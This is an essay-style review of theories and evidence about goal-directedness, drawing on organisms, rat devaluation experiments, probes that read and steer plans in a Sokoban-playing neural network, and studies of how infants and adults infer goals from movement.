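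Defenders of the account therefore require more than self-maintenance. A living thing makes many of the parts that keep it alive, such as the membrane around a cell, whereas a flame doesn't make its wick. Mossio and colleagues require a closed circle of dependence and also differentiation, meaning that different parts of the system help maintain it in different ways. A flame is too uniform to be differentiated in this sense. Differentiation matters because if one part can fail while the others compensate, it makes sense to say which part has gone wrong.

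The boundary is still not sharp. McShea and Babcock point out that a hurricane forms an eye and a surrounding wall of cloud, which help to keep air flowing through it. They agree that it lacks the full circle of dependence found in organisms, but they still count it as goal-directed. Someone who wants to exclude the hurricane has to say how much of itself a system must produce, and any exact amount seems hard to justify.

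So far this explains what keeps an organism alive, but not why someone looks in the fridge for a particular drink. Barandiaran and Rama connect the two through a hierarchy of goals. A man at a party may go to the kitchen for ginger ale because he wants his usual drink, which makes him feel at home among his friends. If the kitchen has none, he may try other means to the same goal, such as going to a shop and then a café. If they all fail, he moves up the hierarchy and considers why he wanted the drink.

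They set conditions for the whole course of an action, and reject the simpler idea that a goal is whatever state a system settles into. On that simpler view, a system could never fail, because wherever it ended up would count as its goal, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. Their first condition is that the goal must help to start or shape the behaviour. A woman who finds a fifty-euro note in the street was not walking along in order to find it, although she does bend down in order to pick it up. During the action, the system must be able to compensate for disturbances or get round obstacles. When the action ends, its success or failure must affect what the system does next. Someone who succeeds goes on to something else, while someone who fails tries again, tries another way or gives up.

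These conditions handle the cat fairly well. If it has not caught a mouse after an hour, it may try another hole or go home to eat. A clockwork cat that crouched by the hole until its spring ran down would not change its behavior in this way. Barandiaran and Rama similarly deny that a faulty washing machine has a goal when it keeps repeating the same cycle. They accept that a man who knocks several times at a door has one, since knocking again is a reasonable way to get someone to answer.

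Barandiaran and Rama illustrate mistakes with an experiment on infants between eight and twelve months old. An adult hides a toy in one place, A, and the infant finds it there. After at least three rounds of this, the adult hides the toy in another place, B, while the infant watches. A few seconds later the infant reaches for A. The more often the toy has been at A, the more likely the mistake, and infants do better if allowed to stand up for the search at B. Barandiaran and Rama argue that the infant is still trying to get the toy, but its habit of reaching for A no longer serves that goal. If so, the infant has made a mistake relative to its own goal, not only relative to what the experimenter expected.

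Self-destructive behaviour is harder to explain, since the norm is supposed to come from what keeps the system going. A heavy smoker may go out in the rain and try several shops to find cigarettes. His behaviour is persistent and flexible, but it is shortening his life. Barandiaran and Rama can answer that behaviour has its own organisation, distinct from the body's. Habits strengthen the brain connections that produce them, and together they form a way of life that can maintain itself at the body's expense. Smoking may be part of that way of life. Barandiaran and Rama add that a habit on its own is more like a parasite than a person, so a norm that comes only from the habit would hardly be a norm for the smoker.

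A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is a harder case, because he destroys his habits along with his body. His act seems to express the kind of man he is, and so to fit the way of life he had built up, but it doesn't maintain that way of life. We can identify his goal without finding anything that it maintains. Self-maintenance may explain how creatures with goals came to exist, even if not every goal ultimately serves it.

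Of these accounts, this one comes closest to finding norms in the system as it is now, since what a living thing needs in order to continue doesn't depend on the observer. But Barandiaran and Rama describe a goal as a constraint on how the whole activity unfolds, not as an item stored inside the system, and they say that nothing there has to encode it explicitly.

### Three debates about goals

These accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because they do not all try to explain the same thing. Okasha distinguishes three contexts in which biologists attribute goals. In the mid-twentieth century, biologists asked why living processes in general, from the growth of an embryo to the migration of a bird, seemed purposeful. Researchers who study animal behaviour ask whether an animal acts on a mental representation of what it wants. Evolutionary biologists explain a trait by treating the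 organism as an agent trying to survive and reproduce.

The selectionist account fits the evolutionary context well because the "goal" there is the function of a behaviour, as with the honeybees that eat other workers' eggs. This kind of explanation concerns where a behaviour came from, not what the animal has in mind, so the duplicate cat does not undermine it.

Accounts based on feedback, fields and self-maintenance belong mostly to the debate about living processes in general. Okasha doubts that these processes share anything beyond seeming goal-directed to us, since we learn nothing about how a salmon finds its stream from knowing how a tadpole turns into a frog. If they share nothing more, the category of goal-directed processes comes from us, even though the processes themselves exist independently of us.

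Okasha thinks goal-directed processes could form a real category if they shared some internal feature. Mayr had suggested that a genetic program controls them all, but Okasha doubts this, because genes respond to their surroundings as well as carrying instructions. He finds it more promising to suppose that the system contains a state that represents the goal. The system could compare this state with its actual condition and act to reduce the difference. The representation need not be conscious, and it could exist even when the goal does not, which would explain why a cat waits for a mouse at an empty hole. It is less clear that anything in a tadpole's genes represents a frog.

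Whether an animal has such a representation is partly a question for experiments, and Okasha thinks the answer will vary. The piping plover, a small shore bird, pretends to have a broken wing when a predator comes near its young, and it adjusts the display to where the predator is and how it moves. Carolyn Ristau, who studied the plovers, argued that they want to lead the intruder away. Experiments showed that the jumping spider *Portia* does not plan its route to its prey, though its behavior can seem just as purposeful. It will make a long detour, even one that takes the prey out of sight, and it appears to survey the ground before it sets off. At each moment it chooses a direction by a simple rule, which depends on whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view.

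## Evidence on whether goals are represented inside animals and trained networks

Okasha suggests that some systems contain a state representing their goal, which gives realists about goals something to look for. Two systems may behave identically even though only one contains a state that represents the outcome and steers its behaviour towards it. On this view, only that system has a goal in the demanding sense. An observer could tell which one it is only by seeing how the two behave in different circumstances or by looking inside them.

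### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. The number of things anyone can type in an hour is enormous but finite, so programmers could in principle list every hour-long conversation in which one party's remarks all make sense. When the tester types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After each further reply, the machine does the same with the conversations that match the whole exchange so far.

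The list would be enormous. If the tester could choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn, and the programmers wrote one reply to each possible sequence of remarks, they would need 10³⁰ replies for the tenth turn alone.

Block thinks this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He argues that looking up stored answers does not produce intelligence, however good the answers are. He accepts that Martians might behave like us, have very different processes inside, and still be intelligent. He admits that he can't say exactly what the machine lacks, but thinks one clear example is enough to refute a definition of intelligence based on behaviour.

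Block's lookup-table example also applies to goals. He argues that an intelligent being's senses could pass on only a finite number of different signals, so a table could in principle run a robot or a conversation. A mechanical mouse could have a table that gives a movement for every possible series of sights and smells. It would take whatever route to the cheese was open, and dig if someone buried the cheese. A measure based on description length would count the mouse as an agent, as it would AlphaGo's network, but no state inside the mouse stands for getting the cheese. To make it look for ham instead, you would have to rewrite a huge number of entries, whereas you can change the temperature a thermostat maintains by turning one dial.

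Nobody could build such a table. So when a real animal copes with a situation new to it and its ancestors, something more compact than a table probably produces the behaviour. Behaviour can be good evidence for a represented goal, even though the mechanical mouse shows that the right behaviour doesn't guarantee one.

### A robot that shoots at blue

Most systems without a represented goal are much cruder than Block's machine, and a change of circumstances can reveal that they lack one. The blogger Scott Alexander describes such a system in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*. The robot rolls forward, sweeps its camera around and measures how blue the picture is. If the blue passes a threshold, it fires a laser at the blue spot and moves on. An observer would say its goal was to rid the world of blue things.

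Suppose a grey projector in the room produces a hologram of a blue object. Destroying the projector would remove the blue, but the robot ignores the projector and shoots at the hologram, to no effect, every time it enters the room. If someone puts a lens over the camera that makes yellow look blue, the robot shoots yellow things and leaves blue ones alone. Alexander adds a human-level intelligence that can observe the robot but has no control over the program. The intelligence may understand how holograms work, and be horrified to find itself shooting at yellow, but the laser keeps firing.

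Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". One could still attribute a goal to the robot by saying that it wants to minimise whatever its present camera registers as blue, except holograms. He calls this overfitting. Like the story about the thermostat and the bomb, this description has to repeat the whole program. Any goal of destroying people in blue uniforms belonged to the robot's makers.

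A reader's comment below *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a second robot that behaves like the original but has a simple model of the world, a flat grid of coloured cells. This robot always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and it chooses actions that it expects to leave fewer blue cells. It also wastes its shots on the hologram, because its model is wrong. The original robot's failure with the hologram therefore shows that it lacks something, but not whether it lacks a goal or an accurate belief.

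You could tell the robots apart by correcting the second robot's predictions. If it predicted that shots pass through holograms and that hitting the projector makes the holograms disappear, it would attack the projector, even though its preference for fewer blue cells hadn't changed. The first robot has no predictions to correct, so you could only give it a new rule. Another commenter says more generally that the first robot's decisions do not depend on how the future depends on those decisions.

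The female digger wasp *Sphex* leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes out to drag the cricket inside as food for her young. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported that he made one wasp do this forty times. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent but is a fixed routine.

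The philosopher Fred Keijzer reviewed the original observations and found them less clear than the usual story. Fabre himself saw some wasps drag the cricket straight in without another inspection after he had moved it two or three times, and later observers also got mixed results. Keijzer concluded that cognitive scientists had been repeating the story mechanically. Even forty inspections would leave some doubt that the wasp lacks a goal, since something might have entered the burrow while she was fetching the cricket. To show that an animal has no goal, an experimenter needs a change after which the old behaviour clearly no longer serves that goal.

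### Rats that stop pressing

Psychologists have made such a change with rats. A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or it may press from habit, in which case the sight of the lever triggers the pressing and the food has merely strengthened that link. Both rats press and get fed, but if the food becomes unattractive, only the rat that presses to get it has a reason to stop.

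In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free, whatever they did. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in a second. Adams and Dickinson then gave half the rats an aversion to the food they had earned and the other half an aversion to the free food. Experimenters usually do this by making a rat ill after it has eaten the food. When the rats could press the lever again, but no food came, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others in both experiments.

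Each part of this design rules out another explanation. The rats got no food during the test, so they had to rely on what they already knew. If food had still come, they could have learned during the test that pressing brought something unpleasant, and they would have pressed less even if pressing was a habit. The control group rules out the possibility that an aversion to any food makes a rat press less. A further test confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

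Adams and Dickinson's rats learned during training that pressing the lever brought a certain food, and later learned that the food was bad. They had never pressed the lever and received food they disliked, but they behaved as if they had combined these two facts, as the second robot would with its corrected model. The mechanical mouse with the giant table would also pass this test, but only because its programmers had foreseen the illness and written an entry for it.

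More training can remove the effect. In experiments that Anthony Dickinson discussed in 1985, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the pellets were paired with illness, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. The well-trained rats would refuse the pellets when offered them, so they had learned that the pellets were bad, but their pressing no longer depended on this knowledge. In pressing the lever, they had become more like the first robot, although they could still act on what they wanted in other ways.

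*Motivational control after extended instrumental training* describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press for pellets and some were then tested when less hungry. These rats pressed about as much as the hungry ones, unless they had already eaten the pellets while less hungry. Apparently a rat has to learn by eating that pellets are worth less on a fuller stomach. If so, a stored estimate of the food's value controls its pressing, and that estimate can be out of date. How much the experience of eating the pellets while less hungry reduced pressing also depended on how much training the rats had had.

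A rat might approach a lever simply because the lever has come to signal food, and find the lever less attractive after the food has made the rat ill, without knowing anything about what pressing does. The psychologist Wayne Hershberger showed that approach can be misleading evidence that an animal knows what its actions do. He gave chicks a food bowl that moved away twice as fast as they ran towards it and came to them if they backed off, but they kept running after it. Dickinson and colleagues, however, reported evidence in 1996 that rats' lever pressing does depend on its consequences.

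Pressing a lever to get food and pressing it from habit depend on different parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select movements. Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Bernard Balleine found that rats with damage to its inner part, the dorsomedial striatum, kept pressing after the food had lost its value, although undamaged rats with the same training cut back. Rats with damage to the outer part, the dorsolateral striatum, cut back even after training that had made pressing a habit in undamaged rats. Before the food lost its value, an observer watching the rats press could not have told which were doing so from habit, but the difference already existed and depended on which part of the striatum was working.

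### Plans inside a Sokoban player

A trained neural network is easier to examine than a rat, because researchers can read and change every number in it. In 2024, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to estimate their goal-directedness score, which depends on which two processes are considered as possible sources of a policy. They generated 10,000 small decision problems, each with ten states and four actions, then worked out the best policy for half of them and picked a random policy for the other half. The most useful feature for telling the two kinds apart was whether a policy's actions left the agent in the same state, which happened more often with random policies.

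Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, on maths problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of one) in an answer, and others from a single token picked at random. A classifier learned to tell these copies apart by their activations, the numbers a network calculates as it runs. When tested on copies trained with different maths problems, it still put those that had learned from one token, ten tokens and all tokens in the right order. The kind of training had therefore left a trace in the model. But Xu and Rivera used feedback on few tokens as a stand-in for goal-directedness, so this trace is much weaker evidence of a represented goal than a state that represents an outcome would be. The classifier also used only the activations, so it could not show whether the trace affected the model's behaviour.

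In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues read and altered a network's internal states. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull, so a box in the wrong corner stays there and the puzzle becomes impossible. The network learned from 250 million moves, and its designers gave it no explicit model of what each move would do. Earlier researchers had noticed that networks of this type play better if they have to wait before moving, as if they were planning, but a complicated set of rules of thumb might have had the same effect.

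The board has 8 × 8 squares, and each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for each square. Bush and colleagues tested whether they could predict from those numbers what would happen on the square later in the game. There were five possible outcomes: the next box to leave the square goes up, down, left or right, or no box ever leaves it again. For each outcome, they trained a set of 32 weights, multiplied the network's numbers by them and added up the results. The outcome with the highest total was the prediction. This classifier, called a linear probe, has only 5 × 32 = 160 weights, so it is unlikely to be solving the puzzle itself. A second probe predicted from which side the player would next step onto the square, if at all. Both did far better than probes given only the board.

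When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions for the whole board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with a gap. The routes grew during the first few moves, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Some routes changed when their first version was blocked, and in one example a box's route switched to a different target. Making the player stand still for five moves gave the network 15 extra rounds of calculation, during which the probes' predictions became more accurate. During training, the network began to benefit from extra time at about the same stage that the probes began to work well.

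A probe can predict a network's behavior from information the network doesn't use, so the important experiment tested whether changing the network's activations changed its behavior. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which a box could take a short or a long route to a target. Without intervention, the network chose the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations on the squares of the short route, and the weights for the direction of the long route at its start. They counted a success only if the player went on to solve the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with the weights of untrained, random probes.

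| Layer altered | Player took the long way: trained probe | Random probe | Box took the long way: trained probe | Random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random probes succeeded in nearly a third of cases in most of these comparisons, and the rate varied greatly from one random probe to another. Some of the successes, especially with boxes in the first layer, may therefore come from disturbing the network. Such disturbance does not plausibly explain the difference between 80.6% and 4.1% in the third layer. In the examples Bush and colleagues illustrate, the arrows also changed to show the long way before the player had finished taking it.

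The experiment changed the player's route, but in every success the boxes still ended up on the targets. The results are good evidence that the network represents what it is going to do, and that these representations guide its actions. They are weaker evidence of a state that represents the final outcome. To show that, someone would have to find a state that, when altered, made the player push the boxes somewhere else as skillfully as before.

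### Goals that combine

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes goals as representations that control behaviour rationally and are compositional, meaning that they combine with one another and with knowledge of the world. For example, a woman who wants to run the Boston marathon will train. If she also wants to avoid injury, she will lengthen her runs gradually, and if she then hears that stretching prevents injuries, she will start to stretch. If she ran five miles every morning only out of habit, hearing about stretching wouldn't change what she did.

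Abel and Ho use the example of a rat seeking cheese to show why it matters that the goals themselves combine. On one occasion the rat wants a big cheese straight ahead and a small blue one to the side of the path. On another, it wants the big cheese and a small pink one on the other side. Averaging the two routes may produce a straight line to the big cheese that misses both small ones, whereas combining the goals before working out a route lets the rat collect all three. A system that stored only its past movements would have no stored goals to combine.

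Control and composition separate these cases, though Abel and Ho don't offer them as necessary and sufficient conditions for having a goal. They treat devaluation experiments as tests of composition, since the rat has to combine its goal with new information about the outcome. A thermostat's setting controls the heater, but the thermostat can't use the information that a window is open. The robot that shoots at blue can't use what it learns about projectors. The Sokoban network falls in between. Bush and colleagues found examples in which it formed routes in levels with extra boxes and targets, and in levels where walls appeared or vanished during play, but nobody gave it a new goal to combine with the old one.

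Abel and Ho borrow a distinction from linguistics between a goal's form (its syntax) and its meaning (its semantics). "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but report the same event. Similarly, a man may aim to eat out less or to cook at home more. The two aims lead to much the same behaviour, but the second makes planning easier because he can start with one dish instead of all the restaurants to avoid.

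A small change to a reward can also change which behaviour it encourages. Suppose a runner gives herself a point for every minute by which she beats the previous day's time. If she alternates between 50 and 45 minutes over the same course, she earns five points every second day without ever getting faster. If she also loses a point for every minute by which she falls behind, each cycle earns her 5 − 5 = 0 points. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 result about which extra rewards of this kind leave the best behaviour unchanged. A runner with the corrected points and a runner who thinks only of the marathon may therefore train identically, even though only one of them keeps a daily score in her head.

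Some forms of reward can't express certain goals. Abel and Ho restate a theorem about rewards that depend only on the present experience. Suppose a man picks a left sock and then a right sock, each black or white, and wants them to match. If each choice earns a fixed number of points regardless of the other, the two matching pairs have the same combined score as the two mismatched pairs, because both sets of pairs use each of the four socks once. So the matching pairs can't both score higher than the mismatched ones. The man needs a reward that takes account of the sock he is already wearing. A researcher who searched his brain for a fixed value attached to each sock could wrongly conclude that he didn't care whether his socks matched.

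### What the interventions leave open

An instrumentalist can accept all these results and reply that "goal" is still our name for something that can be described physically as firing neurons or a list of numbers. Researchers usually define planning by the use of an explicit model of the world. Bush and colleagues studied a network that lacks one, so they used a definition they call "pragmatic", which requires only that the network form possible courses of action, evaluate them by their predicted consequences and act on them. They also chose what the probes should look for. Xu and Rivera say that their definition relies on the intentional stance, even though their classifier reads a model's internal states. The instrumentalist may add that a good fit between the labels and the system is not itself a property of the system, as Rajcic and Søgaard argued about measures of goal-directedness.

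The interventions answer part of this question. Adding the weights for "never step here" worked much better than adding random ones, which it should not have done if the phrase were only a convenient label. So the state it describes makes a difference to what the network does, in the interventionist's sense, and we can use the label to predict that difference. If adding the weights for "left" had made boxes go right as often as left, that label would have failed the test, and Bush and colleagues would have had to withdraw it.

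But a successful intervention can fit more than one description of what it changed. After the researchers added "never" to the squares of the short route, the network could be described as no longer planning to use that route, as believing it was blocked, or as disliking those squares. Under all three descriptions, we would expect the player to take the long route. The same problem arises with the rats. A rat that has been ill may no longer want the pellets, or it may want them as much as ever but expect them to make it ill again. In either case, it would press less.

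Further experiments can narrow down the possible explanations. If the network represented the short path as blocked, it should also stop routing boxes through those squares, whereas a change only to the player's own plans might leave the boxes' routes alone. Watching how the rat reacts when a pellet touches its tongue could help show whether it fears illness or is disgusted by the taste, since the two reactions may look different.

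How much of the behaviour one state controls also matters. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever, pull a chain and run through a maze for the same pellets, and one bout of illness makes it do all three less. The actions have no movement in common, and nobody has trained the rat to give up any of them. We would expect this result if the actions depended on a shared state that represents the pellets and their value, but not if each were a separate habit. This applies Bennett's unity condition to the animal's internal states, and it gives the realist a reason, independent of any observer, to call the shared state a goal.

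## How people infer goals from movement

People usually infer a system's goals from how it moves, seldom looking inside it first. Psychologists have found that even cardboard triangles can seem to have goals when they move in very simple ways.

### A fight between triangles

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a section that opened and closed like a door. They asked 34 women to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely as moving shapes, and even she called the large triangle "he" by the end. Most of the others wrote about people, and two wrote about birds. Nineteen told a connected story, often one in which a man plans to meet a woman and she arrives with another man.

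Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36 women, to treat the movements as the actions of people. Their answers show how far viewers agree, but not that viewers see people without prompting. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar, and 33 said the disc went into the rectangle to escape or hide from the fight. They agreed less about the reason for the fight. Half thought two men were fighting over a woman, 11 thought the large triangle was simply a bully, and one saw an angry mother whose children had come home late.

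A third group, of 44, saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. Viewers attributed a blow to whichever figure moved first, so a blow from the large triangle became a blow from the small one when the film was reversed. The door never moved anywhere in the film unless a figure was touching it, so viewers always saw the figure pushing the door, not the reverse. The goals they described therefore depended closely on what was on the screen.

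Heider and Simmel used words such as "fight" and "chases" in their summary of the film because a purely geometrical account would be "too complicated and too difficult to understand". One verb replaces the positions of several figures in hundreds of frames, which is the kind of simplification Dennett had in mind. The triangles had no goals of their own. Heider and Simmel had moved the cut-outs a little at a time between exposures, presumably with the fight already planned. Viewers who saw a fight had found a real pattern, but the goals behind it belonged to the film-makers, just as the puppet's goals belonged to the Martians.

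The basic finding has held up. *"Apparent Behavior" Revisited* (1973) replaced the free descriptions with rating scales and supported the original results. In a 2005 study by Clark Barrett and colleagues, the movements on the screen came from people trying to chase, fight or court one another in a computer game, so viewers' answers could be right or wrong. Adults in Germany and Shuar adults in the Ecuadorian Amazon both identified these activities from the movements alone far more often than chance would predict.

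Not everyone describes the triangles as characters. In 2004 Andrea Heberlein and Ralph Adolphs reported on a woman with damage to both amygdalae, structures deep in the brain that are important for emotion. She could see the film well but described it as shapes moving about. The description therefore depends on the observer as well as the movements. The same is true of colours, since a colour-blind person may fail to distinguish them even when the surfaces differ.

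### An unnecessary jump

Infants can't describe what they see, so experimenters measure how long they look at it. Infants gradually lose interest in a display they see repeatedly, and then tend to look longer at something unexpected. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues used this method in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), showing infants an animated ball that jumped over an obstacle to reach a larger ball. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters removed the obstacle. The ball then either went straight to the larger one or made the same jump as before, with nothing in its way.

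The infants looked longer at the familiar jump than at the straight path, even though the straight path was new. If they had remembered only the movement, the new path should have surprised them more. The natural explanation is that they thought the ball was trying to reach the other one and expected it to take the shortest available path. The ball had to jump while the obstacle was there, but jumping was a waste of effort once the obstacle was gone.

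Gergely and colleagues tested whether infants simply find a ball that jumps over nothing more interesting to watch. They showed other infants the same jump with the obstacle standing out of the ball's way, so that the jump was needless from the start. These infants did not look longer at the jump in the test, presumably because they had never seen the ball move efficiently and so did not expect it to.

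A more serious alternative is that infants have no idea of a goal and rely on low-level cues, simple features of movement such as speed or direction. They may have learned that things travel in straight lines along the ground unless something is in front of them, which would also make the needless jump surprising. Liu and Spelke (2016) tested this with six-month-olds, using curved paths that differed in how much effort they wasted. The infants responded to a new curved path according to its efficiency, which a rule about straight lines would not produce. They also expected efficient movement from a figure that had earlier moved wastefully, which they would not have done if they had simply expected things to keep moving as before.

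Infants also seem to infer goals without seeing a face or a hand. Surian and Geraci (2012) list earlier experiments in which infants interpreted the movements of a box, a flat disc and a shapeless furry object in terms of goals. But experience may matter in the first months. Three-month-olds cannot yet reach for things properly, and according to Liu (2021) they are uncertain what to expect of someone else's reach unless they have had some experience of reaching. This result could mean that infants have to learn what effort is, or that they start with the idea of effort but don't yet know which movements are hard.

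The infants in the 1995 paper need not have taken the ball to have a mind, despite the paper's title. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, point out that an infant needs only the action, the obstacle and the end-state. From these she can work out that jumping is a sensible way past the obstacle, without supposing that the ball believes the obstacle is there or wants to reach the other side. If Csibra and Gergely are right, the first goals that children attribute are end-states rather than desires, and an infant could apply the same reasoning to a thermostat.

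### Effort as a measure of value

People who see someone climb over a wall for an apple, but not for a pear, conclude that he prefers apples. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, asked whether infants reason in this way too. They assumed that an observer credits an agent with maximising

U = R − C

where R is the reward of reaching the goal and C is the cost of the action. An agent should then act only if the reward exceeds the cost.

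In the first experiment, a character jumped a low barrier to reach one target but refused to jump a medium one. It jumped the medium barrier to reach a second target but refused a high one. If the barriers took 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to jump, the character must value the first target at between 1 and 2 units and the second at between 2 and 3. Infants then saw the character standing between the two targets on level ground, where both took the same effort to reach. If they had worked out which target it valued more, they should have been surprised when it went to the other.

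They looked longer at that choice in three experiments, with 80 infants altogether:

| What stood in the way | Infants | Went to the less valued target | Went to the more valued target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 seconds | 21.8 seconds |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 seconds | 27.1 seconds |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

The character had approached each target equally often and made the same pleased noise before each successful attempt, so neither the number of approaches nor the noise could explain the difference. But higher barriers also require longer, faster jumps, and the infants might have been attending to length or speed. The ramps controlled for both. Because the character still went higher on steeper ramps, the third experiment had it jump across gaps of different widths, always to the same height. Before these jumps, the infants saw a ball roll into each gap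 and shatter.

Effort separated the two targets in all three experiments, whereas no single feature of the movement, such as height or length, did. The looking times would also fit a cruder rule, that characters go for whatever used to lie beyond the bigger hazard. But it is hard to see why an infant would adopt that rule unless she already assumed that anyone who puts up with a hazard does so for a reason.

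Liu and colleagues also compared their full model with simpler ones that used only costs, only rewards, or particular cues to either. Only the full model accounted for these results together with several earlier findings. This is good evidence against those simpler models, though someone could invent a better cue-based one. The differences in looking time are averages. With the ramps, the gap was under four seconds, while individual infants typically differed from the mean by 13 seconds or more. The experiments show a tendency in infants as a group, but don't establish whether infants are born with it or acquire it by watching people and lifting their own arms.

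### Working backwards from a route

Adults can give numerical answers, so researchers can test a model of their reasoning more precisely. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) told people that they were watching intelligent aliens, shown as small circles, each heading for a goal marked A, B or C. The aliens could not walk through walls but could go through gaps in them. The animation stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was.

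Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, maze) ∝ P(actions | goal, maze) × P(goal | maze)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results for the different goals must be scaled to add up to 1. The last term is the prior, the probability of each goal before the alien moves. The term before it comes from planning. Each step has a penalty, 1 for a straight step and √2 for a diagonal one, and the alien chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(−β × the expected total penalty of reaching the goal that way). As in maximum entropy goal-directedness, the alien chooses the best action more reliably when β is higher.

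A simplified maze with two goals shows how this works. A wall stands between the alien and both goals, and there is a gap in the wall. To reach A, it costs 10 to go round the top of the wall and 12 to go through the gap. To reach B, it costs 14 to go round and 10 to go through. We see the alien go round, and we set β at 0.5. The probability of that route is then

for A: e^−5 / (e^−5 + e^−6) ≈ 0.73

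for B: e^−7 / (e^−7 + e^−5) ≈ 0.12

If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability of A is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12) ≈ 0.86, because an alien that wanted B would probably have used the gap. If there had been no gap, the alien would have had to go round to reach either goal, so the same movement would not have been evidence for either one and the probability of A would have stayed at 0.5. The result also depends on how likely each goal was beforehand. If nine aliens in ten go to B, this one is still slightly more likely to be going to B, with a probability of about 0.6.

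Now suppose that the alien, having passed the wall, turns towards B. Let that step have a probability of 0.9 if it is going to B at that moment and 0.1 if it is going to A. What we should conclude depends on what we assume about goals:

| Assumption | Probability of A before the turn | Probability of B after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| The goal never changes | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| The alien has a one in four chance of swapping goals at the wall | 0.86 | 0.81 |
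| Only the last step counts | 0.50 | 0.90 |

For the last row, the final step before the turn leads equally well to both goals. In the real experiment, viewers of a similar maze rated A nearly twice as likely as B before the turn, then quickly switched to B. Only the second assumption fits both judgements well.

Baker and colleagues tested these three assumptions and a fourth, that an alien may visit a subgoal on the way to its final goal. The first experiment had 16 participants and 99 animations. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the alien had had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw an alien's past routes and predicted how it would travel from a new starting place. The correlations between the models and people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match, were:

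| Model | Goal during the journey | Goal in hindsight | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule that counts only the last step, a low-level cue, predicted people's judgments in the first experiment almost as well as the best model. On most routes the last step points towards the same goal as the whole path, so a person using the cue would usually be right. The rule failed when the last step was ambiguous but the earlier route was not, because people used the earlier route. It also failed in the third experiment, where people had to notice that an alien made a detour through the same spot from several starting points. Similarly, if a woman always passes the market on her way home, even when she comes from the doctor's, you conclude that she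 has something to do there.

No single model best matched the viewers' answers in every experiment. Baker and colleagues also calculated, without using those answers, which model made the aliens' routes most probable. In each experiment, it was the same model that best matched the answers, so the match probably isn't just a result of having enough models to fit whatever people said. People seem to have changed their idea of a goal to suit the routes they saw.

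The close match does not mean that people carry out these calculations. Baker and colleagues leave open whether viewers apply a theory of how agents behave or imagine what they would do in the alien's place. They also fitted β and the other settings to the judgements, and compared the models with average judgements, which may hide people who reasoned quite differently. They told the viewers that the aliens were intelligent and had goals, so the experiments show how people choose between goals but not how they decide whether something has one.

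The model does show what people add to the evidence, namely the assumption that agents avoid needless effort. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that nobody can infer a goal from behaviour without some assumption about how goals lead to actions. If the viewers had thought that aliens always look for the worst route, they would have concluded that this one wanted B when it went round the wall. Infants who cannot yet talk seem to assume that agents avoid needless effort too, since they expect a ball not to waste it.

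*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to goals that concern others, such as helping someone up a hill. In 2007, developmental psychologists had shown infants one shape pushing a struggling climber up a hill and another pushing it down, and reported that the infants later reached for the helper. When 37 laboratories repeated the experiment together, about 49% of the infants who saw a climber chose the helper, no better than chance. Because the experiment tested what infants like, they could have understood what both shapes were doing without preferring either, but their choices no longer give us a reason to think that they did.

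### Purposes for rocks and rivers

The triangles and the aliens moved as if they had goals, but the psychologist Deborah Kelemen has studied how people explain things that don't. Young children told her group that rivers exist so that crocodiles have somewhere to live, and that rocks are pointy so that animals won't sit on them and smash them. She gave these examples in an interview, *Do leaves exist to provide shade* (2012), along with her favourite, that mountains came to exist to weigh the earth down and stop it flying away.

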